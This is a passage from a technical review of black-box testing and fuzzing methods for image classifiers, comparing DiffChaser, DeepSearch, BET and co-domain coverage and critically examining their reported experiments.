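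The fuzzers also did not get equal resources. DeepSmartFuzzer can try up to 200 mutated versions of a batch before keeping one, and Demir and colleagues compare the number of inputs kept without giving the number of queries. They also extended the two-hour limit to as much as 24 hours for some DeepSmartFuzzer runs, but never for TensorFuzz, which adds inputs one at a time and might have needed days.

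Only the 2019 version reports error counts, and only for DeepSmartFuzzer on LeNet-1. About 18% of the inputs it generated under TensorFuzz's criterion fooled the network, compared with 17% under k-multisection coverage and 6% under each of the corner-region criteria. The paper reports no such figures for the other two fuzzers, so the experiments show that tree search raises coverage, but not that it finds more errors.

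## DiffChaser and DeepSearch: searching with outputs and no coverage

TensorFuzz, DeepHunter and DeepSmartFuzzer all reward new behaviour, in the hope that some of it will turn out to be wrong. If the tester knows what kind of error to look for, a more direct rule is to keep the mutants that come closer to it. For a changed label, the gap between the two highest logits measures closeness, because the label changes when the gap passes through zero. Applied to the earlier three-class example, the rules make different choices:

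| Input | Logits | Gap | Keep if new ($L = 1$) | Keep if closer than the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (4, 1, 0) | 3.0 | – | – |
| Mutant 1 | (3.8, 1.1, 0.1) | 2.7 | drop | keep |
| Mutant 2 | (2.9, 1.9, 0.2) | 1.0 | keep | keep |
| More confident mutant | (5.1, 0.2, −0.1) | 4.9 | keep | drop |

The second rule accepts small steps in the right direction. It doesn't need a growing corpus, because the fuzzer can discard an image once it has a better one. DiffChaser and DeepSearch, both from 2019, follow this rule and use only the model's output scores.

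### DiffChaser: searching near the boundary

DiffChaser looks for inputs on which a model and its compressed copy disagree. Comparing accuracy can miss such disagreements, as *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) shows for quantized language models. Two models with 90% accuracy may fail on the same inputs, or they may fail on entirely different ones, in which case one is right and the other wrong on 20% of all inputs. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give a milder example, in which an image classifier and its 8-bit copy both scored 91.20% but labeled 62 of the 10,000 test images differently.

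Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DiffChaser*, start from the observation that a model and its compressed copy divide up the inputs in almost the same way. They disagree only in the thin strips between the original's class boundaries and the copy's. Images there are near-ties between two classes, as in TensorFuzz's 16-bit test, so DiffChaser searches for near-ties directly, using a genetic algorithm:

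1. Make 1,000 copies of the seed and add white noise to each, with a limit on how far any pixel may move.
2. Run the models on all the images. Stop if one model still gives the seed's label and the other doesn't.
3. Score every image by its gap and keep the one with the smallest gap unchanged.
4. Replace each of the others with a child. To choose each parent, draw a few images at random and take the best of them. The child gets some of its pixels from one parent and the rest from the other.
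5. Give each of the child's pixels a fixed chance of changing to a random value between 0 and 255, then return to step 2.

Step 4 is called crossover. If one parent has helpful noise in the top half of the picture and another has it in the bottom half, a child can inherit both.

The score, or fitness function, is

$$\text{fitness}_k(x) = T_0(x) - T_k(x)$$

where $T_0$ is the highest logit, $T_1$ the second highest, and so on. Lower is better. With $k = 1$ the search looks for a tie between two classes, and with $k = 2$ for a three-way tie. Xie and colleagues tried every $k$ from 1 to 9 on 50 seeds per model. Setting $k$ to 1 generally found a disagreement soonest, and on two small MNIST networks it found more than twice as many as other settings, though they were less varied. To steer towards a particular wrong label, the tester replaces $T_k$ with that label's logit.

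If the tester can read both models' logits, half the population searches for near-ties in the original's logits and the other half in the copy's. If the copy runs on a phone that returns only labels, the whole population searches for near-ties in the original's logits, and the tester needs only the copy's labels to detect a disagreement.

### DiffChaser's comparison with TensorFuzz

Xie and colleagues gave DiffChaser, DeepXplore and TensorFuzz the same 100 seeds for each model, with two minutes per seed. They made the copies by cutting 1%, 50% or 100% of the weights to 16 bits. The table shows the share of seeds from which each tool found a disagreement:

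| Network | Weights cut | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 1% | 95% | 6% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| ResNet-20 | 1% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |

DiffChaser's lead over TensorFuzz is far too large to be due to chance. DiffChaser was also faster when both tools succeeded. On the fully cut ResNet-20, it took 26 seconds per disagreement, while TensorFuzz took 57.

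TensorFuzz's 0% and 2% on the fully cut MNIST networks are far below the roughly 70% that Odena and Goodfellow reported on their own MNIST classifier. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. Odena and Goodfellow cut the activations to 16 bits as well as the weights, which adds rounding at every layer, and they don't mention a two-minute limit. Xie and colleagues had to modify TensorFuzz to run on models built with another library, Keras, and they don't give the pixel limit that DiffChaser used. The table is good evidence that aiming for near-ties beats TensorFuzz at this task under a short time limit, but it doesn't show that the original 70% was wrong.

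Xie and colleagues then tested TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, the tools that convert models for Android and Apple devices. Even without quantization, conversion to TensorFlow Lite produced disagreements for 4% to 18% of seeds, and conversion to Core ML for 85% to 100%. They suggest that implementation or platform differences, such as the handling of floating-point numbers, may be responsible. Quantizing to 8 bits raised TensorFlow Lite's figures to between 98% and 100%. On Core ML, 16-bit quantization gave 84% to 100%, about the same as conversion alone, so quantization may not have caused most of those disagreements.

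These rates count seeds from which the search found at least one disagreement, so they don't measure how often the models differ. *DiverGet* (2022), which presents a rival tester, reports that DiffChaser's average divergence rate was only 2.78% on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. The paper suggests that DiffChaser's reliance on white noise may be one reason.

### The price of a population

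DiffChaser also uses many queries, which Wang and colleagues criticise too. With a population of 1,000, it generates about 1,000 new images per round. When Xie and colleagues targeted specific wrong labels on LeNet-5, the search succeeded in 77 of 90 cases but took 76 rounds on average, or roughly 76,000 images.

Tian and colleagues measured how many queries it took to find ordinary disagreements on 21 pairs of models, where one query means running one image through both models. DiffChaser needed 3,642 queries per disagreement on average, while their own tool, DFLARE, needed 25. DFLARE also succeeded on every seed. DiffChaser's success rate was mostly above 95% on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models but only 12% to 21% on three ImageNet models, with a limit of three minutes per seed.

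DFLARE keeps one image instead of a population and makes one mutant at a time, using the same kinds of mutation as DiffChaser in this test. It also scores the difference between the two models' highest probabilities. Tian and colleagues point out that DiffChaser's fitness function never compares the models. An image can be nearly tied between labels in both models, and both can still give it the same label.

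### DeepSearch: one query per pixel

*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) describes a feedback-directed fuzzer that tests a single classifier. It starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and uses the classifier's scores as feedback. Changes to the image must stay within an L-infinity bound. The paper assumes that each query takes time or money, as it does with a commercial online model.

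The method builds on a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

The label is A if the score $f(x)$ is positive and B if it is negative. An attacker can lower the score as far as the bound allows by moving each pixel with a positive weight to its lowest permitted value and each pixel with a negative weight to its highest. A black-box tester doesn't know the weights but needs only their signs, which it can find by querying the model. If raising a pixel's value raises the score, its weight is positive.

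Take three pixels with values (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), a limit of 0.1 on each change, and the hidden score $f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 + 0.1$. The tester sees only the last column of scores:

| Query | Pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.5 |
| Raise pixel 1 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.7 |
| Raise pixel 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| Raise pixel 3 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.7) | 0.6 |
| Combine the best directions | (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) | −0.1 |

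The tester lowers pixels 1 and 3, because raising them increased the score, and keeps pixel 2 raised, because raising it reduced the score. This combination changes the label from A to B after five queries, although no single pixel could have done so alone. Of the eight ways to push all three pixels to their limits, only this one changes the label. With $n$ pixels there are $2^n$ such combinations, but the tester still needs only about $n$ queries to find the best one.

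A neural network isn't linear, but Zhang and colleagues assume it is nearly linear within a small enough bound. If the combined image still gets the right label, DeepSearch repeats the process from that image. With more than two classes, $f$ is the gap between the correct class's score and that of its closest rival. One query returns every class's score, so extra classes add no queries. On networks with a defence, Zhang and colleagues had more success lowering the correct class's score directly.

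### Grouping pixels and shrinking the change

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a full pass would take about 3,072 queries. DeepSearch reduces this by moving blocks of neighbouring values together, an idea it adapts from an earlier attack, Parsimonious. With 4 × 4 blocks, the image has 192 blocks and a pass takes about 192 queries. If the label hasn't changed after a pass, DeepSearch divides each block into four and tries again. Large blocks are less precise because values that should move in opposite directions may share a block.

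Grouping reduces queries by less than one would expect from these numbers, because DeepSearch moves groups in batches of 64 and can stop before finishing a pass. With 4 × 4 blocks instead of no initial grouping, the average fell from 462 queries to 247 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and from 2,292 to 963 on a defended one. The success rate hardly changed. The median on the undefended network was 196, close to the number of queries in a single pass, so one pass was probably enough for many images.

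After finding an error, DeepSearch keeps the direction in which each pixel moved and uses bisection to find the smallest distance that still changes the label. In the three-pixel example, moving every pixel by a distance $d$ gives a score of $0.5 - 6d$. Distances of 0.05 and 0.075 leave the label at A, and 0.0875 changes it to B. Further bisection approaches 0.0833, and no smaller change would work on this classifier. On a real network, the best directions may differ at the smaller distance, so DeepSearch searches again within the tighter bound and repeats until it finds nothing new.

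### How DeepSearch compares with other black-box attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSearch with four attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. Parsimonious treats the choice between each pixel's highest and lowest value as a combinatorial problem. SimBA adds or subtracts randomly chosen patterns. QL-NES estimates the gradient from queries, and Bandits does the same but also uses assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

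No pixel could change by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. The limit was 20,000 queries per image, or 10,000 for ImageNet. The defended networks had trained on adversarial images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries:

| Network | DeepSearch | Parsimonious | Bandits | SimBA | QL-NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 100%, 229 | 100%, 337 | 99.2%, 762 | 84.7%, 1,675 | 62.4%, 2,157 |
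| SVHN, defended | 83.1%, 1,808 | 78.9%, 2,174 | 55.3%, 2,819 | 65.9%, 2,687 | 40.5%, 5,574 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100%, 247 | 100%, 339 | 92.6%, 838 | 71.6%, 1,311 | 52.8%, 1,360 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 47.7%, 963 | 47.4%, 1,228 | 39.2%, 2,952 | 41.2%, 2,425 | 30.1%, 4,408 |
| ImageNet | 99.3%, 561 | 98.3%, 660 | 92.1%, 930 | 61.0%, 4,379 | 90.3%, 2,300 |

DeepSearch had the lowest average query count throughout, 15% to 32% below Parsimonious. But these averages exclude failed attacks, which matter on the defended networks. If every failed attack on defended CIFAR-10 used the full 20,000 queries, DeepSearch would average about 10,900 queries per image and Parsimonious about 11,100. Their success rates there differ by 0.3 percentage points.

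The averages also exclude the queries that DeepSearch uses to shrink the change. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the largest pixel change in its final images averaged 1.64% of the brightest pixel's value, compared with 3.36% for Parsimonious. A tester who wants the smaller change needs more than the 247 queries in the table.

Later attacks used even fewer queries than Parsimonious. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes square patches at random positions, and it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than another recent L-infinity attack. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes Square Attack as needing significantly fewer queries than both Bandits and Parsimonious.

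### Closer or newer?

DFLARE's results are some evidence against dropping novelty altogether. Its score combines the difference between the models with a small bonus for a pair of outputs unlike any seen before, which it checks with a nearest-neighbour search much like TensorFuzz's. The bonus matters only when two images have almost the same difference. Yet when Tian and colleagues removed it, the average success rate fell from 100% to 83% and the number of queries rose about 55-fold.

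That average covers a wide range, from less than sevenfold on the CIFAR-10 models to between 63- and 193-fold on the MNIST models. MNIST classifiers are probably so confident that both models' highest probabilities are close to 1, and small mutations barely change the difference between them. The score then cannot guide the search, and the bonus keeps the search moving until it can.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, compared the two goals separately. Their tool searches for disagreements among pictures from an image generator. It can reward images on which the models' probabilities differ most, images that look least like the disagreements already found, or both. They tried each option on two pairs of CIFAR-10 models:

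| Goal | Disagreements found | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between models | 109,146 and 90,811 | 739 and 893 |
| Difference from earlier finds | 14,538 and 11,746 | 2,656 and 2,652 |
| Both | 80,700 and 62,596 | 2,397 and 2,396 |

Searching for errors found more than seven times as many disagreements as searching for novelty, but those disagreements were much more alike. Combining the two goals kept about 70% of the disagreements and 90% of the diversity. Novelty here refers to the pictures rather than the network's activations, so this does not directly test TensorFuzz's rule, but it does show that a search can lose diversity by pursuing only errors.

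A graded score doesn't help when the outputs show no sign of an error before it occurs. In a search for NaNs, for example, DeepSearch would have no score to lower until one appeared, whereas TensorFuzz could still keep mutants that produced new activations.

A tester who suspects a particular cause can sometimes supply the missing score. DiffChaser might have found the NaN that Odena and Goodfellow planted if its fitness had been reversed to widen the gap between logits, but not a NaN with a different cause.

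## BET: black-box against white-box at a fixed query budget

BET (Black-box Efficient Testing), which Wang and colleagues presented at ISSTA in July 2022, gives each image a fixed number of queries and uses them to find as many errors, with as many different wrong labels, as it can. By contrast, DiffChaser stops at its first disagreement, and DeepSearch uses its remaining queries to shrink the change it has found. BET uses only the model's class probabilities, yet in the paper's experiments it found more errors than white-box testers did with the same number of queries.

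### Why patches work better than noise

BET is designed for convolutional networks, which slide filters over an image. At each position, a filter multiplies each pixel $i$ it covers by a weight $w_i$ from its kernel and adds up the results. If a tester changes each pixel $i$ by $\delta_i$, the filter's output changes by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$.

Take a kernel with four weights, 0.5 and 0.4 in the top row and −0.2 and −0.3 in the bottom row, and let each pixel move by 0.1:

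| Top two pixels | Bottom two pixels | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| raise both | lower both | 0.14 |
| raise both | leave alone | 0.09 |
| raise both | raise both | 0.04 |
| raise left, lower right | raise left, lower right | 0.02 |

Moving all four pixels in random directions changes the output by 0.06 on average. As with DeepSearch's linear classifier, the largest change comes from matching each pixel's direction to the sign of its weight. Wang and colleagues call a group of neighbouring weights with the same sign a continuous zone. BET has no access to the weights, so it moves all the pixels in a patch in the same direction and relies on some patches lining up with zones.

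A patch that covers the whole kernel can do worse than noise, as the third row shows. But the kernel also passes over the patch's edges. Where it straddles the bottom edge, only the kernel's top row lies on changed pixels, and the output moves by 0.09. The same change occurs all along the edge, so neighbouring outputs move in the same direction and their changes can add up in the next layer. Random noise moves neighbouring outputs in different directions, so their changes partly cancel.

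The argument depends on trained filters having zones of a useful size, but the paper doesn't measure zone size. Any kernel can be divided into zones, because a zone can be a single weight, but patches would work badly on a filter whose signs alternate like a chessboard.

An experiment with Square Attack gives better evidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the changes their attack made to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always altering the same number of pixels at each step:

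| Pixels changed | Signs | Average queries to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Separate for each pixel | 401 |
| Scattered | Shared within each colour | 339 |
| In a square | Separate for each pixel | 153 |
| In a square | Shared within each colour | 73 |

Sharing signs more than halved the number of queries when the pixels formed a square, but did little when they were scattered. Keeping the pixels together helped even with separate signs, which Wang and colleagues' argument about signs doesn't explain. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that a square has room for more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. A 6 × 6 square holds 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter, while a 2 × 18 strip of the same area holds none.

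### One wrong label after another

BET searches for each wrong label in turn:

1. Choose the wrong label that the model considers most likely for the original image, leaving out labels already tried.
2. Divide the image into large slices of equal size.
3. Raise or lower the values in one slice by the full amount that the L-infinity bound allows, and query the model.
4. If the model mislabels the result, save it as an error.
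5. If the result has a higher probability for the chosen label than the current best image, make it the current best and try the neighbouring slices next.
6. After trying every slice, cut the slices into smaller ones and go through them again.
7. When the label's share of the queries runs out, return to the original image and choose the next label.

For differential testing, the score in step 5 also rewards disagreement between the model under test, $C$, and the other models, $C_i$:

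$$\text{score}(x) = C(x)[l] + \sum_i \big|C(x)[l_0] - C_i(x)[l_0]\big|$$

Here $l$ is the wrong label that BET is aiming for and $l_0$ is the original label.

The slices can be squares or lines. BET tries the largest slices in both shapes and compares what fraction of the probability lost by the leading class goes to the chosen label. Suppose squares take 0.30 from the leading class and add 0.15 to the chosen label, while lines take 0.20 and add 0.14. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.7, so BET uses lines, even though squares added slightly more to the chosen label.

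When BET returns to a slice, it reverses the earlier change, so every altered value is at one limit or the other. The paper describes choosing a random direction for each value that is still unaltered. Read literally, this would produce the scattered noise BET is meant to avoid, so the whole slice presumably shares one direction.

DeepSearch and Parsimonious also move blocks of pixels to their limits and then divide the blocks. BET differs mainly in that it continues after the first error and spreads its queries over many labels. This leaves few queries for fine adjustments on large images. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, or 147 slices of 1,024. In the experiments, BET targeted 50 wrong labels with 600 queries each. If the slices halve in size at each stage, the first two stages use 441 queries, and the remaining 159 cover about a quarter of the next stage.

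### One candidate at a time

BET keeps only the current best image, whereas DiffChaser maintains a large population. BET makes one candidate from that image at a time, so it can use each result before making the next query. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of BET that made 5, 15, 20 or 25 candidates per step. With the same number of queries, the one-candidate version did best on all six networks.

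This policy derives from stochastic greedy search, which picks the best of a random sample at each step. That search is guaranteed to get reasonably close to the optimum on problems with diminishing returns, where each addition helps less than it would have helped earlier. Neural networks don't generally behave this way, so the six trials are stronger evidence for the policy than the theory is.

The trials compare query counts, not running time. A graphics processor can run 25 candidates in one batch much faster than it can run them one at a time. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a batch fuzzer consistently found far more violations than a one-input-at-a-time version in the same running time. BET could recover much of this speed by working on many images at once and batching one candidate from each.

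### The comparison with DiffChaser

Wang and colleagues used 5,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes). Every method had 30,000 queries per image and could change each pixel value by at most 13 on the 0–255 scale.

They first compared BET with their own reproduction of DiffChaser, looking for disagreements between networks and their compressed copies. These are six of the twelve pairs they tested:

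| Network and copy | Errors per image, BET / DiffChaser | Wrong labels per image | Images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 VGG16, 8-bit | 10,296 / 1,779 | 5.8 / 2.6 | 100% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, 8-bit | 7,136 / 6.7 | 6.2 / 0.8 | 100% / 33.6% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, 16-bit | 281 / 0.2 | 2.0 / 0.1 | 96.5% / 1.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet ResNet56, 8-bit | 860 / 107 | 10.2 / 1.8 | 100% / 51.6% |
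| ImageNet VGG19, 16-bit | 185 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.7 | 96.8% / 11.4% |
| ImageNet ResNet50, 8-bit | 8,611 / 360 | 29.4 / 4.8 | 100% / 72.4% |

BET found more errors and more wrong labels on all twelve pairs. It found about twice as many wrong labels for both VGG16 pairs on CIFAR-10, less than 7 times as many for five of the twelve pairs, and 44 times as many for one. These results don't match the range of 7 to 40 times given in the paper's text.

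The query budget also favors BET over DiffChaser. With a population of 1,000, DiffChaser uses up 30,000 queries in about 30 rounds, fewer than half the rounds its targeted searches on LeNet-5 took on average. The reproduction must also have continued past the first disagreement to collect thousands of errors, but the paper doesn't say how. DFLARE, which needs far fewer queries, would have been a harder baseline to beat.

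### The comparison with white-box testers

For errors in a single model, Wang and colleagues compared BET with ADAPT, DeepXplore and two versions of DLFuzz. They ran each white-box tester with two coverage criteria and kept the better result. The table leaves out one version of DLFuzz and gives the average number of errors per image, followed by the number of different wrong labels:

| Network | BET | ADAPT | DLFuzz, rotating rules | DeepXplore |
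|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 VGG16 | 16,264; 9.0 | 13,131; 8.3 | 11,428; 6.9 | 10,783; 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | 14,272; 8.9 | 11,681; 8.9 | 11,739; 7.9 | 8,804; 8.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet VGG16 | 8,843; 48.2 | 6,546; 41.8 | 4,697; 16.8 | 3,542; 12.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet ResNet56 | 9,016; 49.6 | 8,438; 36.6 | 5,433; 5.8 | 4,983; 4.6 |
| ImageNet VGG19 | 7,060; 49.8 | 3,155; 27.1 | 1,032; 7.5 | 209; 2.6 |
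| ImageNet ResNet50 | 7,467; 34.7 | 5,410; 3.8 | 1,199; 1.1 | 2,116; 1.4 |

BET found the most errors on every network, ranging from 7% more than ADAPT on ResNet56 to more than twice as many on VGG19. The two found the same number of different wrong labels on one CIFAR-10 network, where only nine are possible, but BET found nine times as many as ADAPT on ImageNet ResNet50.

These white-box testers all ran on code released with ADAPT, which Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020) describe in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*. The code uses its white-box access to change the image so that the outputs of ten neurons at a time rise, not to look for wrong labels. The testers differ mainly in how they select those neurons. In this code, "DeepXplore" means choosing inactive neurons at random in a single network. It lacks the part of the original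 that drives several models to disagree, so its 1.4 labels on ResNet50 are weak evidence of how DeepXplore would perform as Pei and colleagues designed it.

BET and the testers it was compared with therefore differ in their goal as well as their access to the network's internals. A fairer test of the effect of access would give a gradient-based tester the same goal as BET, which is to raise the probability of one wrong label after another. Wang and colleagues expect that BET would find more errors if it had access to the kernels.

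BayesWarp, a later white-box tester, shows that the goal matters (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026, *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*). It also aims for one wrong label after another, and it changes only the parts of the image that most influence the model's answer. With 10,000 mutations per image, Duan and colleagues' preferred version found 46% more errors than ADAPT on VGG19 and 97% more on ResNet50. It found errors for every ImageNet seed, while ADAPT found them for 81% and 83% of seeds. Duan and colleagues list BET among earlier methods but ran no black-box tester, so they don't show how much BayesWarp gains from white-box access.

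### What an equal budget means

A black-box query takes one forward pass through the network. A gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which require roughly the same amount of computation when the tester only needs gradients for the pixels. Lee and colleagues' code uses each gradient for three mutants and checks each mutant with another forward pass. Three mutants therefore take about five passes, or 1.7 per mutant, compared with one for BET.

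Wang and colleagues don't say whether gradients count towards their "query/inference budget". If they don't count, ADAPT made 30,000 mutants with about 50,000 passes, and BET found more errors with less computation. If they do count, ADAPT made only about 18,000 mutants, and BET found more errors with the same amount of computation. But another 12,000 mutants, enough to match BET's number, would have raised ADAPT's totals by two thirds if they produced errors at the same rate. That would have put ADAPT ahead of BET on every network except VGG19.

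Running time also depends on other work. Lee and colleagues gave all their testers the same time, including TensorFuzz, which computes no gradients. In ten minutes on LeNet-4, TensorFuzz made 74,881 mutants and ADAPT made 31,889. In an hour on ResNet-50, TensorFuzz made 9,237 and ADAPT made 8,469, a difference of only 9%. Both made fewer than three mutants a second on ResNet-50, though a graphics processor can run the network much faster than that. Most of the time probably went into recording the outputs of the network's 94,123 neurons. BET doesn't record these outputs, so its advantage might be larger in time than in queries, but the BET paper gives no running times.

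Methods with the same mutation budget can take different amounts of time. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, BayesWarp made as many mutants as ADAPT but took about 25% longer on VGG19 and 76% longer on ResNet50. These figures compare total running times, calculated by multiplying the reported seconds per error by the number of errors. They undercut the claim that BayesWarp finds more errors without extra computation, at least on ImageNet.

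### The missing run of TensorFuzz

Wang and colleagues didn't run TensorFuzz. For differential testing, they cite an earlier result in which DiffChaser outperformed it. They give no reason for leaving TensorFuzz out of the single-model tests, which compared BET only with white-box methods.

Lee and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how TensorFuzz might have done. They tested two MNIST and two ImageNet networks, each with two coverage criteria, and kept mutants very close to their seeds. In all eight settings, TensorFuzz made more mutants than ADAPT but found no errors. In the neuron-coverage runs, a simple white-box baseline that raised the outputs of randomly chosen neurons found about 190 errors per image on LeNet-4 and 1,135 on VGG-19.

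BET's results suggest that TensorFuzz wasn't limited by a lack of access to the model. Neither tool computes gradients, but BET changes whole patches and keeps the changes that move the model closer to a wrong label, while TensorFuzz adds white noise and keeps inputs that produce new coverage. This evidence is indirect because the two experiments used different bounds and images. Running TensorFuzz with BET's patches would show how much of the difference comes from the mutations and how much from the rule for keeping them.

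### How many of the errors are different?

On VGG16 with CIFAR-10, BET's 16,264 errors make up 54% of all its queries. Such totals are almost inevitable because, once the current best image has the wrong label, each new candidate differs from it in only one slice and will usually have the wrong label too. BET counts every such candidate as an error, even if it doesn't keep the candidate for further changes. It averages about 1,800 errors per wrong label, and many of them are probably near-duplicates.

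White-box testers can also produce many errors with little variety. Lee and colleagues ran the "best" version of DLFuzz, guided by which neurons were most active in each layer, on LeNet-4 with 20 seeds. It averaged 1,080 errors per seed, more than any other tester, but all of its more than 21,000 errors came from a single seed and had the same wrong label. ADAPT averaged 956 errors per seed, and its errors came from 16 seeds and covered 48 combinations of seed and wrong label.

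Counting labels is therefore more informative than counting errors. On ImageNet ResNet50, BET's results average 215 errors per label, compared with about 1,400 for ADAPT. But label counts also favour BET, because it targets 50 labels while the other methods don't target any. Several labels can also result from the same fault. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and one weakness in recognising fur could lead the model to confuse a dog with several of them.

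The share of images with at least one error is even less informative here. BET reached 100% on all six networks, but this is easy with 30,000 queries. Square Attack found an error for every image on a ResNet-50 with an average of 73 queries, under a similar limit on each change (0.05, compared with BET's 13/255, or about 0.051).

### Errors that vanish on rounding

An image file normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many networks receive the values scaled to a range such as 0 to 1. A gradient-based tester works with the scaled values and can make changes smaller than one step, such as raising a value from 100 to 100.4. Thousands of these changes together can alter the label, but they all round back to the original values when the tester saves the image, and the error disappears. Wang and colleagues call this inactivation. BET avoids it because it changes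 values by whole numbers.

In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 open-source tools for making adversarial images and found that rounding reduced the success rates of 14. Eight of these lost more than 50 percentage points, and in the worst cases the success rate fell from 100% to about 10%.

The effect of rounding depends on the size of the changes. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, which is small compared with the 13 steps that Wang and colleagues allowed. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that rounding rarely affects a simple attack that changes values by 10%, but does affect their own attack, which makes much smaller changes. A high inactivation rate under a limit of 13 steps would mean that many errors came from changes far below the limit or lay just across the border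 between two labels.

Wang and colleagues report that rounding made 91.7% of ADAPT's errors inactive on Tiny-ImageNet's ResNet56. ADAPT's 8,438 errors per image must therefore have been counted before rounding, because 8,438 survivors would imply more than 100,000 errors from 30,000 queries. On this reading, only about 700 of ADAPT's errors survive, and BET's count is nearly 13 times ADAPT's instead of 7% higher. On CIFAR-10, ADAPT's rates were 48.4% on VGG16 and 22.4% on ResNet18, so BET's lead would grow to 140% on VGG16 and 57% on ResNet18.

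The ImageNet rates can't be used for any such calculation. For VGG19, the table of inactivation rates lists 100.0%, 52.4%, 92.4% and 40.2% for the four white-box testers. The table of success rates, meaning the share of images with an error, lists the same four numbers in the same order. The numbers for ResNet50 also match exactly, and those for VGG16 on Tiny-ImageNet nearly do. Two different measures are very unlikely to agree to one decimal place eight times, so one set of ImageNet figures is probably a copying mistake. Neither set can be used without knowing which is correct.

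Even where the rates are sound, inactivation is a flaw in particular tools, not a drawback of white-box access. A gradient-based tester can round each mutant before running it through the network, so it counts only errors that a saved image would reproduce. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before reporting success rates, and when rounding made an attack fail, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

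### Retraining on the errors

Wang and colleagues also tested whether BET's errors could improve a model. They made 500 from training images, added them to the training set and trained each network for five more epochs, meaning five passes through the data. As a control, they gave the same extra training without the errors:

| Network | Accuracy before | With BET's errors | Original data only |
|---|---|---|---|
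| CIFAR-10 VGG16 | 83.26% | 85.58% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | 85.34% | 87.03% | 84.78% |
| Tiny-ImageNet VGG16 | 51.37% | 54.41% | 51.94% |
| Tiny-ImageNet ResNet56 | 46.42% | 47.88% | 45.48% |

Adding the 500 error-causing images to the training set gave an accuracy 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points above the control on all four networks. This is a large gain, since the images add only 1% to CIFAR-10's training set and 0.5% to Tiny-ImageNet's. The control rules out extra training time as the explanation. But the gain may not depend on the network getting the added images wrong, because altered images can improve training even when the network already labels them correctly. Testing this would require a second control with 500 images that BET had changed by the same amount without causing an error.

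## Co-domain coverage and test diversity: measuring a test set without internals

If BET finds no errors, the tester can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was too narrow. A measure of how thorough the tests were would help, and researchers have proposed several that don't require access to the model's internals. Some use the model's outputs, and others use only the test inputs.

### A grid over the outputs

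*Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2024) reduces each of a network's answers to the predicted class and its probability. These place the answer in a grid with one row for each of the $N$ classes and $M$ equal columns for probabilities from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, a network labels a ship "truck" with a probability of 0.689. With ten columns, the image belongs in the truck row, in the column from 0.6 to 0.7.

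Co-Domain Coverage (CDC) is the share of cells that at least one test has reached. If $\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)$ is the number of tests recorded in a cell, then

$$\mathrm{cdc} = \frac{|\{(r,c) : \mathrm{Cov}(r,c) > 0\}|}{N \times M}$$

Each cell accepts at most $k$ tests. A stricter version, k-cdc, divides the number of accepted tests by $N \times M \times k$.

Gupta and colleagues' fuzzer, CoDoFuzz, uses DeepHunter's loop and its limits on mutations. It crops, rotates, blurs or otherwise alters a seed, and keeps the mutant if the mutant's cell still has room. With ten columns and $k = 1$, the earlier three-class example comes out like this:

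| Input | Logits | Top class, probability | CDC | Distance rule ($L = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (4, 1, 0) | A, 0.936 | – | – |
| Mutant 1 | (3.8, 1.1, 0.1) | A, 0.916 | drop | drop |
| Mutant 2 | (2.9, 1.9, 0.2) | A, 0.697 | keep | keep |
| Mutant 3 | (1.9, 2.4, 0.3) | B, 0.578 | keep | keep |
| More confident mutant | (5.1, 0.2, −0.1) | A, 0.987 | drop | keep |

The two rules differ only on the more confident mutant, which CDC drops because the seed already fills the cell for confident A's.

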